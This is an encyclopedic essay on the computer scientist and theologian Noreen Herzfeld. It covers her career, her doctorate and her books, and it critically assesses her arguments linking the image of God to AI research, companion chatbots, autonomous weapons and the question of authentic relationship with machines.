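# Noreen Herzfeld: Career and Books of a Computer Scientist and Theologian

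## From mathematics and computer science to theology, 1978 to 2000

Noreen Herzfeld is a computer scientist and theologian who taught at two Benedictine Catholic institutions in Minnesota from 1982 until she became professor emerita in 2025. In her work on artificial intelligence (AI), she asks why people want to make machines in their own image, and whether anyone can have an authentic relationship with such a machine. Theologians read her partly because she came to the subject early. Fortress Press billed her book *In Our Image* (2002) as the first extensive theological engagement with AI, and a French article, *L'humain imago Dei et l'intelligence artificielle imago hominis* (2023), still opened with the three models she had used in the book.

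The two institutions are the College of Saint Benedict and Saint John's University (CSB+SJU), which share one faculty. Saint John's also has a graduate school of theology, the School of Theology and Seminary, whose presence on campus mattered a good deal to her career. She earned her doctorate at the Graduate Theological Union (GTU) in Berkeley, California, a group of theological schools and study centers that share a library. The GTU is separate from the University of California, which also has a campus in Berkeley.

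### Training and work in computer science

Herzfeld went to St. Olaf College in Minnesota to study sacred music. In Beatrice Institute's *Transcript for Episode 67*, a podcast interview from about 2022, she recalled training there in organ, voice and conducting while also completing a mathematics major. She received her BA in mathematics and music in 1978. She then earned two master's degrees at Pennsylvania State University, an MS in computer science and an MA in mathematics. ZRS Koper, a Slovenian research center where she is a fellow, dates both to 1982. CSB+SJU's *Faculty*, a catalog listing, dates the MS to 1981 and the MA to 1982, which is probably more exact because it dates each degree separately. It also lists an MA from Saint John's in 1994 and the GTU doctorate in 2000.

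She began teaching computer science at CSB+SJU in 1982. When she retired, CSB+SJU's *2025 Academic Affairs Awards and Recognition* (2025) credited her with helping to shape the curriculum of a "fledgling department" and developing classes that nobody had taught there before. She earned tenure in computer science, chaired the department for two terms, and over her career took it through program review and accreditation twice.

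ZRS Koper credits her with more than that, saying that as chair she was instrumental in starting a computer science major for the two colleges and in developing a separate department for the subject. This does not quite fit the colleges' own account, in which she joined a Department of Computer Science on arrival. Probably computer science shared a department with another subject in 1982, and the colleges used the later name for both. Neither account gives a date for the split. Both are also tributes of a sort, one to a retiring colleague and the other to a center's own fellow, so it is hard to judge how much of the founding was her doing. It seems safe to say that she spent her first years building up a new program and teaching subjects new to the colleges.

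### Why she turned to theology

Herzfeld has described her change of field more than once, most fully in the podcast interview and in a teaching profile by CSB+SJU. Her account starts with formal logic, her main interest at Penn State, which is the branch of mathematics that studies which conclusions follow from given statements by explicit rules. She liked how clean it was. A statement was either provable or not, and a program either ran or didn't. She told the Beatrice Institute that she found a lot of comfort in that.

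Teaching made her less comfortable. At some point she took on a course in artificial intelligence, and she began to bring questions of computer ethics into her classes. She realized that she had run away from the "human messiness" of the humanities and social sciences, and that she was now drawn to the questions she had been avoiding.

AI was a good subject in which to notice the limits of logic. Symbolic AI, which had dominated the field, treated thought as basic symbols that a program can combine according to rules. In *Creating in Our Own Image*, Herzfeld (2002) wrote that this approach succeeded quickly in small worlds with strict rules, such as chess, but then stumbled on things that a two-year-old can do, such as recognizing a face in different settings or understanding a simple story. The approach had the neatness that had drawn her to mathematics, and she was explaining its failure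 to students, though she has not singled out that failure as what changed her mind.

The aim of the field puzzled her most. She argued in the interview that computers are most useful as tools when they do what people do badly, such as working through very large numbers or searching huge databases. Usefulness alone would therefore give engineers little reason to make machines resemble people. Yet science fiction writers and computer scientists have kept returning to the dream of a machine that looks and thinks like a human being, so the dream had to have some other explanation.

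The argument is a little hasty, because a machine that does what people already do well can also be useful if it does the work more cheaply. Herzfeld herself wrote in 2002 that computers had displaced people from many roles. But a machine that replaces a clerk to save money does not need a face or a personality, so her question still applies to machines that are given them.

She decided to spend her first sabbatical on a question about AI, some time before 1994, but her accounts differ on what the question was. In the CSB+SJU profile, it is whether anyone should build AI, as opposed to whether anyone can. In the podcast interview and in the Stephen Laurel Brown Foundation's *AI, Theology, and What It Means to Be Human*, a podcast page from April 2026, it is why we want to make the computer in our own image. The two versions are closer than they look, because in the CSB+SJU profile Herzfeld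 goes on to describe her problem as "a question about human motivation", which fits the "why" much better than the "should". She may well have begun by asking whether building AI was right and found that she could not answer until she knew what people wanted from it. That is a reconstruction, and she gave both accounts decades later.

Few people in computer science seem to have been asking the question when Herzfeld took it up, and she would not have met many of them in a young department in Minnesota. According to the same profile, she took it up because nobody else was addressing it, but Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had already argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that there are tasks people ought not to hand to computers. Herzfeld cites the book with approval in the podcast interview.

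Herzfeld told the Beatrice Institute that her sabbatical must be one of the least productive in history, because she "got nowhere". She told CSB+SJU that her background in the sciences had left her "woefully unprepared". A logician can show that a conclusion follows from certain premises, and a programmer can show that a program works, but neither skill helps much in working out why people want something or whether they are right to want it.

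She thought philosophy, psychology or theology might do better. She chose theology partly for a practical reason, since Saint John's, where she already worked, had a graduate school of theology. The other reason was that she had been asking why people want to make the computer "in our image" and recognized the phrase from the first chapter of Genesis.

In that chapter God resolves to make human beings in his image and likeness, gives them rule over the animals, and creates them male and female. Theologians call this likeness the image of God, or *imago Dei*, and have never agreed on what it is. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *Image of God (Imago Dei)* describes one dispute, over whether the human role toward the rest of creation is the image itself or only a consequence of it. Herzfeld sorts most of the answers into three groups. In substantive interpretations, the image is a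 quality that humans share with God, most often reason. In functional interpretations, it lies in what humans do when they act in the world on God's behalf. In relational interpretations, it lies in relationship with God and with other people.

This gave her the workable question of whether people try to give the computer the same image they believe they have from God. It was narrower than the question she took on sabbatical, and it had the advantage of a large literature on one half of it. She could compare the two halves because a theologian's account of what makes humans like God and an engineer's choice of what to copy into a machine both express a view of what matters most in being human.

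Herzfeld had some religious background before she studied theology. She had trained as a church musician, and in the interview she said her theological views changed during her Penn State years, when she began to worship with the Quakers. She moved from a cataphatic view, in which people find God in abundance, toward an apophatic one, in which God is beyond words and people meet him in silence. The Benedictines at Saint John's then influenced her through their understanding of hospitality and their joining of prayer and work. None of this gave her the academic training she had lacked on her sabbatical. She took classes at the School of Theology and Seminary, finished her MA in 1994, and later took a leave of absence to study for a doctorate in Berkeley.

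### The doctorate at the GTU

According to ZRS Koper, Herzfeld worked there under Robert Russell, who was Graduate Theological Union Professor of Theology and Science and directed its Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences. Russell endorsed her first book, praising her for bringing AI and Christian spirituality into "creative mutual interaction", and Fortress Press prints the endorsement on its page for the book. The endorsement is consistent with his having supervised her but doesn't prove it.

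Russell's field suited her because its scholars routinely ask how a science and a religious doctrine bear on each other, which is what she wanted to do. Counterbalance, an online library on science and religion that carries material from Russell's center, has collections on theology and Big Bang cosmology, quantum mechanics, evolution and genetics, and some on computing and robots. A student with two degrees in mathematics and computing and a question about Genesis would not have seemed odd there.

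Herzfeld's case differed from most of the others because AI is something people set out to build, while cosmologists and biologists describe a world they did not make. A theologian can ask whether their findings agree with a doctrine of creation. With AI, Herzfeld had to return to motives and ask why people wanted to build it. The center has since begun its own work on AI. Patheos' *AI and Sin* (2025) reports that researchers there are studying whether an AI can become virtuous and whether it can help a person do so.

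In Berkeley she also first came to know the work of the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr and the Swiss theologian Karl Barth. Both became lasting influences, especially Niebuhr. She told the Beatrice Institute that anyone who has read her work "will see Niebuhr all over it".

Published accounts of the doctorate disagree on three points, of which the easiest to settle is where she earned it. The CSB+SJU profile says the University of California, Berkeley, but the list of degrees at the foot of the same profile gives the Graduate Theological Union (GTU), as do the faculty catalog and the theology department's entry, CSB+SJU's *Noreen Herzfeld*. The GTU also has the dissertation in its records. The profile's writer presumably took "Berkeley" to mean the university. The mistake is especially easy to make because University of California professors sometimes sit on GTU doctoral committees,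 as one did for Andrei Antokhin.

Sources differ on the subject of her doctorate. CSB+SJU give it as Christian spirituality in her profile and as spirituality in the 2025 tribute, while ZRS Koper and *On Second Thought*, a Humanities North Dakota magazine that carried a short biography of her in 2015, give theology. Both can be right. The GTU awards its doctorates in particular areas, such as liturgical studies or ethics and social theory, so hers was most likely in Christian spirituality, and "theology" is the broader name that an outsider would recognize. ZRS Koper lists her MA from Saint John's as spirituality and Humanities North Dakota lists it as theology, probably for the same reason.

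One bookseller's page credits Herzfeld with two doctorates, but her degree lists show only one, from the GTU. Another bookseller, Woodslane, correctly states in its listing for *In Our Image* that she has a doctorate in theology and "advanced degrees in mathematics and computer science". Those advanced degrees are her two master's degrees from Penn State, which a hasty reader could easily mistake for a second doctorate.

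The Graduate Theological Union lists Herzfeld's dissertation under the title *Imago Dei/imago hominis*, with a subtitle about how images of God and of humanity interact in theology and AI. *Imago hominis* means the image of the human, the likeness that people try to put into a machine. Herzfeld opens her abstract by asking what it means, in both theology and AI, for something or someone "to be created in one's own image".

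Her 1999 proposal had a different subtitle. Counterbalance cites it as *Imago Dei / Imago Hominis: Artificial Intelligence and the Human Need for Redemption*. That subtitle would have committed her in advance to the view that people build AI because they want to be saved from something. The final subtitle describes a comparison between two fields, which a computer scientist with no interest in redemption could also follow. She received the degree in 2000.

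Others had begun to work on the same subject. In 1998, Anne Foerst published an article in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, on the image of God and Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Herzfeld discusses Foerst's article in her own 2002 *Zygon* article, which began as a paper she gave on 19 November 2000 at the annual meeting of the American Academy of Religion in Nashville. Her byline in the journal still read Associate Professor of Computer Science.

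## The books of 2002 to 2010: In Our Image, Technology and Religion, and The Limits of Perfection

Herzfeld turned her dissertation into *In Our Image: Artificial Intelligence and the Human Spirit*, which Fortress Press published in April 2002. *Zygon* published a short version of the argument that June. Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, had warned in 2000 that robots might replace the human species as soon as 2030, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, had said 2040. Herzfeld replied in the article that people very likely had much longer, because AI had lagged behind its forecasts since the 1950s. She thought it more useful to ask which part of human nature engineers were trying to copy, since that could determine whether computers replace people or coexist with them.

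### Three images of God and three kinds of AI

Her central claim is that AI researchers have tried to copy the same three things that theologians have proposed as the image of God. She picks one twentieth-century theologian to represent each interpretation.

| Interpretation | Theologian | Where the image lies | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | Reinhold Niebuhr | Reason | Symbolic AI |
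| Functional | Gerhard von Rad | Acting as God's deputy on earth | Weak AI, which takes over particular human tasks |
| Relational | Karl Barth | Relationship with God and other people | The Turing test, and robots that learn from people |

On a substantive view, each person has the quality individually, even when not using it. Niebuhr is a slightly awkward representative of this view, because Herzfeld says in *Zygon* that he considered reason only part of the image, and a note there describes his version as the capacity for self-transcendence. Edwards (2002), in *Our robots, ourselves*, a review for the *Christian Century*, connects reason and self-transcendence by explaining that reason allows people to be conscious of themselves and to look beyond themselves.

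Symbolic AI is the counterpart because its researchers also took intelligence to be something that can exist by itself. If thought is a system of symbols, then a computer, or any other material that can hold the symbols, will do as well as a brain. By 2002 Herzfeld could find only one major symbolic project still going, CYC. Douglas Lenat had conceived it in 1984 as a ten-year effort to give a computer an encyclopedic stock of basic facts, after which it would learn for itself by reading and conversation, but it had yet to show any independent learning. Herzfeld also cites Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who doubted the whole premise and pointed out that few people calculate balance, force and trajectory when they ride a bicycle.

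Von Rad, an Old Testament scholar, began from the Hebrew of Genesis. He preferred to say that God made people "as" his image, so that the whole person is the image, and he noted that the Hebrew word for "image" usually means a material object such as a statue. Ancient kings put up statues of themselves in provinces where they did not appear in person, and von Rad thought people represent God on earth in much the same way. Herzfeld adds archaeological evidence from a ruler's statue found at Tell Fekheriye in Syria in 1979, whose inscription uses the Aramaic equivalents of "image" and "likeness" for the statue itself.

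A functional AI likewise acts as a deputy, but for a human being. Her example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million moves a second and could look fourteen moves ahead, and its programmers did not try to imitate how Kasparov thinks. Herzfeld saw two difficulties with calling this AI. First, nearly every computer program does something that people used to do, so the definition covers almost all software. Second, programs built for separate tasks, each with its own methods, were unlikely to add up to a general intelligence. The second difficulty is now a poor guide to what AI can do, since a single model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

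Barth also began from Genesis, but from the plural in "Let us make humankind", which he took to refer to the Trinity, in which one person can call and another can answer. God then creates human beings "male and female", so that they too face one another. For Barth the image is the relationship itself, first with God and second with other people, rather than the capacity for relationship, which would be a quality that each person has alone.

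### The Turing test as an example

The relational pairing is the least obvious of the three. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge is wrong as often as right, the machine counts as intelligent.

A computer that answers a long multiplication instantly and correctly reveals to the judge that it is a machine, so Turing expected a machine built for the test to get some sums wrong. Herzfeld takes this to mean that Turing cared more about relating in conversation than about competence at any task. He also didn't mind how the machine worked, or whether its builders understood it. Conversation suited his purpose because people can talk about anything else they do.

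Turing also thought that a machine might have to acquire its intelligence from people. He estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write in all the background knowledge of an adult. (Herzfeld gives the total as three hundred person-years, but it is three thousand.) Turing suggested building something like a child's mind and educating it. Herzfeld saw that idea at work in Rodney Brooks's MIT laboratory, where Cog and another robot, Kismet, were learning through contact with researchers to do things a baby can do, such as following a moving object with their eyes.

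Herzfeld was describing AI as it stood in 2002. Turing had predicted that by 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, and Herzfeld wrote that no computer had come close. She had tried some of the entrants for the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on the test, and found them easy to fool with a metaphor or a sudden change of topic, both of which current chatbots can handle. *Beyond Capacity-Based Imago Dei* (Istinatun and al-Haqqi, 2026) reassesses the same three models because generative AI can mimic people's thinking, language and social behavior.

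Programs trained largely on text can converse fluently without the kind of upbringing that Brooks was trying to give Cog, which weakens the link between Turing and Barth. It is hard to believe that fluency alone gives them what Barth meant by relationship. Herzfeld had allowed for this. Her *Zygon* article treats the Turing test as only a prerequisite and places it under one of the four conditions from Barth that she later used to structure her 2023 book.

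### Why she prefers relationship

Herzfeld first sets out the three interpretations without choosing among them. Dennis Weiss (2002), a philosopher who reviewed the book for the *Journal for Cultural and Religious Theory*, traces her preference to the later chapters on AI and film. Some parts of her case are stronger than others.

The best of them is about human dignity. Herzfeld writes of visiting a 93-year-old friend who could do very little but was still, to her, an intelligent person in the image of God. If the image lay in what people do, her friend would have lost most of it. By the same reasoning, people who define themselves by their work have good grounds to fear a machine that works better, while those who find their center in relationships, she says, "need not fear replacement". Barth's view can probably include even people who are too ill to respond to anyone, since he puts God's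 relationship with the person first.

She also argues from the history of AI. Researchers had failed to capture reason as an isolated quality, and some now believed that intelligence grows out of social life, so the search for AI seemed to her to support the relational view. This argument is weaker because, by her own account, functional programs had produced the practical successes and Brooks's project was "much too new to assess". The failure of symbolic AI suggests that reason is hard to separate from the rest of life, but it does not show that relationship is at the center of life.

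Herzfeld contrasts HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with friendly film robots such as R2-D2 in *Star Wars*, and concludes that the public wants AI for company more than for its reason or usefulness. But HAL converses very well and would do well on the Turing test, while R2-D2 only beeps. Herzfeld seems to have noticed this problem, because Fortress Press lists a section of that chapter titled "More than the Turing Test". Films are also better evidence of what audiences enjoy than of what engineers want.

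### What she infers about the wish to build AI

In the fifth chapter, Herzfeld returns to the question from her sabbatical of why people want such machines at all. She finds a motive to match each interpretation and criticizes all three.

People who think of themselves as minds hope to live forever by copying their minds into computers. Herzfeld objects that a human being is a finite body as well as a mind, and that Christians do not mean more time on this earth when they speak of eternal life. People who value dominion want machines to extend it, but they risk handing machines decisions for which they themselves remain responsible before God. She points out that Adam and Eve, in Genesis, had to answer for what they did even though someone else had suggested it.

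The third motive is loneliness, which Herzfeld thinks is the deepest. She calls the search for another being to relate to "far more noble" than wanting machines to do our work. But she thinks the search leads to idolatry if people substitute the machine for God and for one another. They would have made "a stand-in for God in our own image", and it would disappoint them.

Her last chapter is more practical and borrows from the *Rule of St. Benedict*, the sixth-century guide to monastic life that the monks around her at Saint John's follow. As Weiss reports it, people should treat computers with respect, as they would any good tool, and should not put dealings with things ahead of dealings with people. Weiss found this too modest, because a computer changes the people who use it in ways that other tools do not. He quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who had visited Cog as a skeptic and caught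 herself competing with another visitor for its attention.

### Critics and predecessors

Weiss found the book clear and well written, but he argued that Herzfeld had to "warp the field" of AI to fit her categories. His best point is that a judge in the Turing test may use conversation to detect intelligence without intelligence being a kind of relationship, just as a parent can detect a fever by touch without fever being a kind of touch. Herzfeld counts CYC as symbolic AI, although Lenat wanted it to hold everyday conversations. She also places Winograd and Flores with the relational thinkers, but they believed that computers would never understand anything.

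Herzfeld's later writing gives him some support. *Cyberspace on Our Minds*, an essay that shares its title with a chapter of her 2009 book, again describes three approaches to intelligence, but the middle one is now the ability to act in an environment with a body. She moves Deep Blue from the functional group to the symbolic one, and Brooks's robots from the relational group to the new embodied one, which also includes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. If she can reclassify the machines this easily, the parallel with theology is looser than the book suggests. Herzfeld also told CSB+SJU that AI had tried the three approaches in the same order as theology, but Turing published his test in 1950, several years before symbolic AI got going.

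Weiss also complained that she left out neural networks, which he called a dominant approach even then. That is the omission that matters most today, because the chatbots that can hold a conversation are neural networks. His remaining objection is that Herzfeld begins by treating the image of God as what makes humans unique and ends by denying any essential difference between humans and other creatures. This is untidy but seems less serious, because an engineer can try to copy what matters most in people without believing that only people have it.

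The theologian Marius Dorobantu (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions*, calls the comparison "remarkable" and sets Herzfeld beside Anne Foerst, who drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same wish to build AI. Herzfeld sees the wish as misplaced longing, while Foerst thinks it expresses a creativity belonging to the image of God. Foerst is also ready to give up any claim that the image sets humans apart from animals or machines.

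Dorobantu's *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) puts the functional and relational interpretations to a harder test by supposing that machines reach human level. An AI might then look after the earth better than people have, which would seem to make it the better image of God on a functional view. Dorobantu replies that humans also have the priestly task of bringing creation closer to God. He defends the relational view by arguing that people form deep relationships because they are mortal and can be hurt, whereas an AI with backup copies is practically invulnerable. Herzfeld's position needs this argument, because her claim that relational beings need not fear replacement holds only if machines cannot relate as people do. Dorobantu also argues that an AI would be too coldly rational to fall in love, but this description fits Deep Blue better than a chatbot trained on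 human writing.

The publisher's claim that *In Our Image* was the first extensive theological engagement with AI is doubtful. Furse (1986), in *The Theology of Robots*, had already argued that Christian theology is consistent with a mechanistic account of human beings. He also asked who should be allowed to create intelligent robots and whether they would sin, and proposed computer models of saints. A reader replied, in *Edmund Furse's The Theology of Robots*, that current theology had little to say about AI if some form of it proved possible. Furse wrote only an article, but John Puddefoot published a book on computers, AI and the human soul, *God and the Mind Machine* (1996), six years before Herzfeld's. Her better claim to originality is her systematic comparison between schools of AI research and interpretations of the image of God.

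### Technology and Religion (2009)

Herzfeld's next book, *Technology and Religion: Remaining Human in a Co-Created World*, is much broader in scope. It began as lectures in Sarajevo, and Templeton Press published it for general readers in a series on science and religion. Kays (2010) explains in a review that Herzfeld looks at how Christian, Jewish and Islamic thinkers judge technologies of the body, the mind and the external environment. According to CSB+SJU's *Computer Science Faculty Books*, the topics under the body include genetic engineering, cloning and cyborgs, those under the mind are AI and cyberspace, and those under the environment are nanotechnology, modified crops and energy. The final chapter is about globalization.

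Her opening chapter offers a way to judge any of these, taken from the Amish. Metanexus' *A Review of Technology and Religion* lists the three questions the Amish ask before they adopt something new: whether it brings tangible benefits to the community or its members, whether it changes the individual's relationship to the community, and whether it changes the community itself. Most buyers ask only about benefits to themselves. The other two questions closely fit Herzfeld's relational view, and a reader can use them without accepting Barth's doctrine of the Trinity.

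*Cyberspace on Our Minds* sets out Herzfeld's argument about immortality in cyberspace, and follows much the same path as the book's third chapter. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to move their minds from one computer to the next and to survive by making frequent backups. Herzfeld points out that this requires a particular idea of the soul. If a person is the memories and thoughts stored in the connections of the brain, then the soul is information, and information can leave the body that first produced it. This idea starts from the strictly physical view that a person is only neurons, but it ends with a soul that can exist without its body, which resembles Descartes's view that soul and body are separate.

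She replies that the Nicene Creed promises a resurrection of the body, and that Paul expected a new kind of body. A computer would only carry on the old creation, which will end. She quotes her teacher Robert Russell, who told her that "Immortality does not just mean more time." She also worries that people who expect to live inside computers have less reason to care about the natural world.

Herzfeld's argument shows well enough that uploading isn't what Christians hope for, but not that uploading is impossible or that someone who only wants more time would be wrong to want it. It also relies mainly on Christian texts, though elsewhere in the essay she draws on Islam, noting that Muhammad rejected monasticism and expected his followers to live active lives.

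The Metanexus reviewer, whom P2P Foundation's *Technology and Religion* names as Eduardo R. Cruz, recommended Herzfeld's book to specialists and beginners but wished it had a conclusion. He also wondered why she had not used the framework of *In Our Image*, where she had developed some of the same ideas more fully. That complaint is fair. Von Rad and Barth appear in the first chapter, and Barth's four conditions return in the third, but the chapter on nanotechnology, crops and energy doesn't use Barth. Herzfeld argues there from the idea that creation belongs to God and that people have natural resources only on loan. A book for readers of three faiths could hardly have relied on the Trinity throughout, but its argument is looser as a result.

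She later became less firm in her preference for relationship as well. In the abstract of *More Than Computers*, a talk from about 2013, she described mind, action and relationship as each essential to human identity.

### The Limits of Perfection (2010)

*The Limits of Perfection* contains the proceedings of a March 2009 conference on religion and science at Goshen College, a Mennonite college in Indiana. Pandora Press of Kitchener, Ontario, published it in 2010. Herzfeld, the invited speaker, gave three lectures with small-group discussions in between, and the college limited attendance to fifty (Goshen College, 2009). Her two public lectures were "Perfection of the Work" and "Does Perfection Exist?" Russell had been an earlier speaker.

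The CSB+SJU catalog misspells the name of her co-editor, Carl S. Helrich, as "Heirich". Helrich was a physics professor who started the conference in 2001, according to The Goshen College Record's *Finding intersections between religion and science*. A review by Snyder Belousek also spells his name "Helrich" and lists him as the editor of the first four volumes of proceedings.

The book is about whether people can attain the perfection they can imagine. The catalog description presents it as a paradox that finite human beings have a limitless vision of what ought to be, and leaves the question open. Herzfeld's answer was probably no. *In Our Image* had described human nature as a self-transcending mind inseparable from a finite creature, and had used this description to argue against people who hoped to escape their limits by becoming software. The same description would also rule out perfection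 in religion, at least as something people could reach by their own efforts.

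## The Artifice of Intelligence (2023): can a person have an authentic relationship with a machine?

Herzfeld returned to Barth's four conditions in *The Artifice of Intelligence* (2023), which Fortress Press published three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She asks whether people can have authentic relationships with an AI, and how AI's growing presence changes the way people relate to one another. Werrett (2024), in a review that shares the book's title, puts her questions more simply as what AI is and what we want it to do. Toy (2024), in a review for Reading Religion, says Herzfeld wrote the book for pastors.

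Herzfeld concludes that nobody can have an authentic relationship with AI. In Barth's *Church Dogmatics*, people meet each other fully when they look one another in the eye, speak and listen, help one another, and do all this gladly. Herzfeld matches these conditions with embodiment, communication, agency and emotion, and gives each a chapter that ends with a case study. She saves her conclusion for the end, so readers learn a good deal about technology before they find out what she thinks it proves. That probably suits a pastor who wants to learn about AI, but anyone checking the argument will find it easier to follow in her talks, where she goes through the conditions in a few minutes.

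### Looking the other in the eye

In Upper House's *AI x Faith*, a lecture in Madison, Wisconsin, on 11 March 2026, Herzfeld applied the conditions to the chatbot husband that Rosanna Ramos had built on Replika, a platform for AI companions. The character is six foot three, has blue eyes and likes to bake, and Ramos says she has never been more in love. She can look into the eyes of his avatar on a screen, but Herzfeld objects that nobody is physically there. When her students tell her that a chatbot is more satisfying than a real boyfriend or girlfriend, Herzfeld replies that it won't bring them chicken soup when they have the flu.

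The soup joke is a poor test, because a robot could carry soup. Herzfeld gave a better account in September 2023 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Social Justice Webinar*, where she said that looking someone in the eye means recognizing them as fully other and fully present. Ramos's husband is hardly other, since she designed him. In April 2026, in The UpWords Podcast episode *What Does It Mean to Be Human in the Age of AI?*, Herzfeld argued that a body makes each of us unique by fixing us in one time and place. A company can run the same chatbot for thousands of customers at once, so it is hard to say who is present.

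Sex robots, one of the book's case studies, show why Herzfeld thinks a mechanical body isn't enough for an authentic relationship. They have faces and take up physical space, but their owners can choose how they look and behave. Herzfeld had already written about them in *Religious Perspective on Sex with Robots* (2017). On the second page of the new book, she mentions plans for a robot brothel, though Toy points out that she confuses Dallas with Houston.

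Toy also reports a more serious objection from disability theologians, who say that Barth makes human relationship depend on physical sight. Herzfeld had already answered this at the webinar, saying that a blind person can of course have an authentic relationship. Her answer works for blindness but less well for people too ill or disabled to recognize anyone, who matter a good deal to her argument, as discussed below.

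### Speaking and hearing

Herzfeld concedes most on this condition. In 2023 she told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI was "pretty good" at speaking and hearing and had, in a sense, already passed the Turing test, a result that had seemed far off to her in 2002. When someone in Madison asked what had surprised her most in thirty years, she named large language models, the systems behind chatbots. She had not expected statistics on an enormous number of words to reproduce so much of human thought and "human relationality".

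She also objects that companies record what people say to chatbots, so users do not know who else is listening. In the Upper House lecture she told of a South Korean companion platform for widows, whose operators waited for the women's credit card numbers and then emptied their accounts. When the government closed it, many of the widows said they felt bereaved a second time. The story supports her warning, but it also suggests that the widows' attachment was real, whatever they were talking to. Her privacy objection is also more to companies and criminals than to machines, and it would not apply to a chatbot run privately on a home computer.

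The book extends the same worry to governments, and Toy thinks Herzfeld gets China wrong. She writes that China assigns its citizens a "social credit" score. He replies that the Chinese government planned a national system for 2020, but that only a loose network of provincial and municipal policies exists. He also dislikes her portrayal of China as a dangerous enemy in a book that is otherwise careful about the technology industry. Her point about surveillance does not depend on the example of China.

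Herzfeld also objects that a language model has words but no experience of the things they stand for. A child in a sandbox learns about gravity by dropping a bucket, about grittiness by touch, and about other people by kicking sand in someone's face. A language model has only descriptions and pictures of all this. She thinks this is why chatbots make things up, and why an AI-generated image of Donald Trump at prayer showed him with six fingers on each hand.

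Several of her examples describe older systems. In the book she tells of a program that could find tanks only on cloudy days and another that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. Both were image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories and can't hold a conversation. The six-fingered hands come from image generators of a few years ago. Chatbots still make things up, but her broader claim that they have no model of how the world works is hard to defend now that AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. She could make the narrower claim that a chatbot has never felt sand, which may be enough for an argument about bodies.

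### Giving aid, and handing decisions to machines

Herzfeld acknowledges that computers help people all the time, but she objects that Ramos's husband can help only with words. The harder question is whether a machine that helps or harms people is an agent that can be held responsible for its actions. Her case studies therefore include lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

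She had written about these weapons before the book, with the retired general Robert Latiff in *Can lethal autonomous weapons be just?* (2022) and alone in an article of the same name for the *Journal of Moral Theology*. She begins from the Christian theory of just war, under which a war must be a last resort and have a just cause, a legitimate authority, a right intention and a reasonable chance of success. Combatants must use proportionate force and must not make civilians their main target. She notes that Islamic rules of war are similar.

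At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* in 2025, Herzfeld contrasted Latiff's view with that of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. Arkin expects autonomous weapons to fight more justly than soldiers because they won't kill out of anger or revenge. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* supports his view on the ground that human soldiers commit war crimes "with frightening frequency". Latiff expects these weapons to make war less just. Herzfeld worries that leaders who risk no soldiers of their own will stop treating war as a last resort, and that battles will move too fast for anyone to make a real decision. She also asks who will answer for the inevitable crimes and mistakes.

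Arkin may be right about conduct in battle, but that wouldn't answer Herzfeld's objection. Even if autonomous weapons led to fewer crimes than soldiers commit, there might be nobody to hold responsible for them. Governments could partly fix this by holding the commander who deploys a weapon responsible for what it does. But it would be hard to blame a commander for decisions made too fast to follow, so her point about speed is the strongest part of her argument.

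She has the same fear about civilian life, where officials might let a program decide on bail or medical treatment and then say that the computer was responsible. Josh Franklin, the rabbi who spoke with her in the 2023 webinar, replied that human judges are badly biased too and that algorithms would probably do better than people alone. He agreed with her that people and machines should decide together.

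Herzfeld went further in her podcast interview with the Beatrice Institute, which Genealogies of Modernity's *Can AI Be Our Neighbor?* summarizes. She said that ethics isn't "rule bound" at all, and argued that if there were a system of ethics that made human society work, we would have found it by now. The argument is not very convincing, since people may know good rules and break them. It also applies better to symbolic programs than to current ones, which learn mostly from examples. She also said that people who expect AI to solve their problems are giving up responsibility for solving them, a simpler point that holds for both kinds of program.

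By April 2026, Herzfeld had said on The UpWords Podcast that nobody should use AI in weapons without a human in the loop, and that AI targeting may have gone wrong in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence and ignored warnings as well as over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

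### Doing it gladly

Herzfeld calls gladness "the real crux of the matter". In 2023 she said that gladness requires consciousness, free will and emotion, and that AI has none of them. In her 2026 lecture she mentioned only freedom and emotion. Her argument still relies on consciousness, though, because an emotion that nobody is aware of would hardly count as gladness.

Herzfeld argues that Ramos's husband isn't free, since he cannot tell Ramos that he doesn't feel like talking tonight. He responds as his makers programmed him to, so in Herzfeld's view he is always under coercion. She contrasts him with her dog, which she says has free will because it sometimes disobeys. The contrast is less clear than she makes it, because chatbots also refuse some requests. She could say that they refuse only because of their training, but breeders have spent thousands of years selecting dogs that bond with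 people. If a dog can be free in spite of that, Herzfeld needs to explain why training rules out freedom in a machine.

Herzfeld follows the psychologist Jerome Kagan, who describes emotion in four stages. For example, a person hears a noise at night, their heart speeds up, their brain interprets the noise and the racing heart together, and they decide what to do. An AI can take in the noise, analyze it and respond, but it has no heart to speed up, so Herzfeld concludes that it only mimics fear. *AI fails to fill the role of 'man's best friend'* (Fritz, 2023) quotes her as saying that the lack of emotion is AI's "biggest shortcoming".

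Herzfeld likes to ask audiences whether they would want a relationship with a sociopath, meaning someone who can work out the right response without feeling anything. The question is effective, but sociopaths are an imperfect comparison because they have bodies, which shows that having a body does not guarantee feeling. People also fear sociopaths because they use others for their own ends, whereas a companion chatbot most obviously serves the ends of the company that sells it.

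### From no body to no relationship

Herzfeld's argument, put in order, runs as follows:

1. An AI has no body.
2. Nothing can feel an emotion without a body.
3. So an AI feels no emotion and cannot do anything gladly.
4. In an authentic relationship, both sides act gladly.
5. So nobody can have an authentic relationship with an AI.

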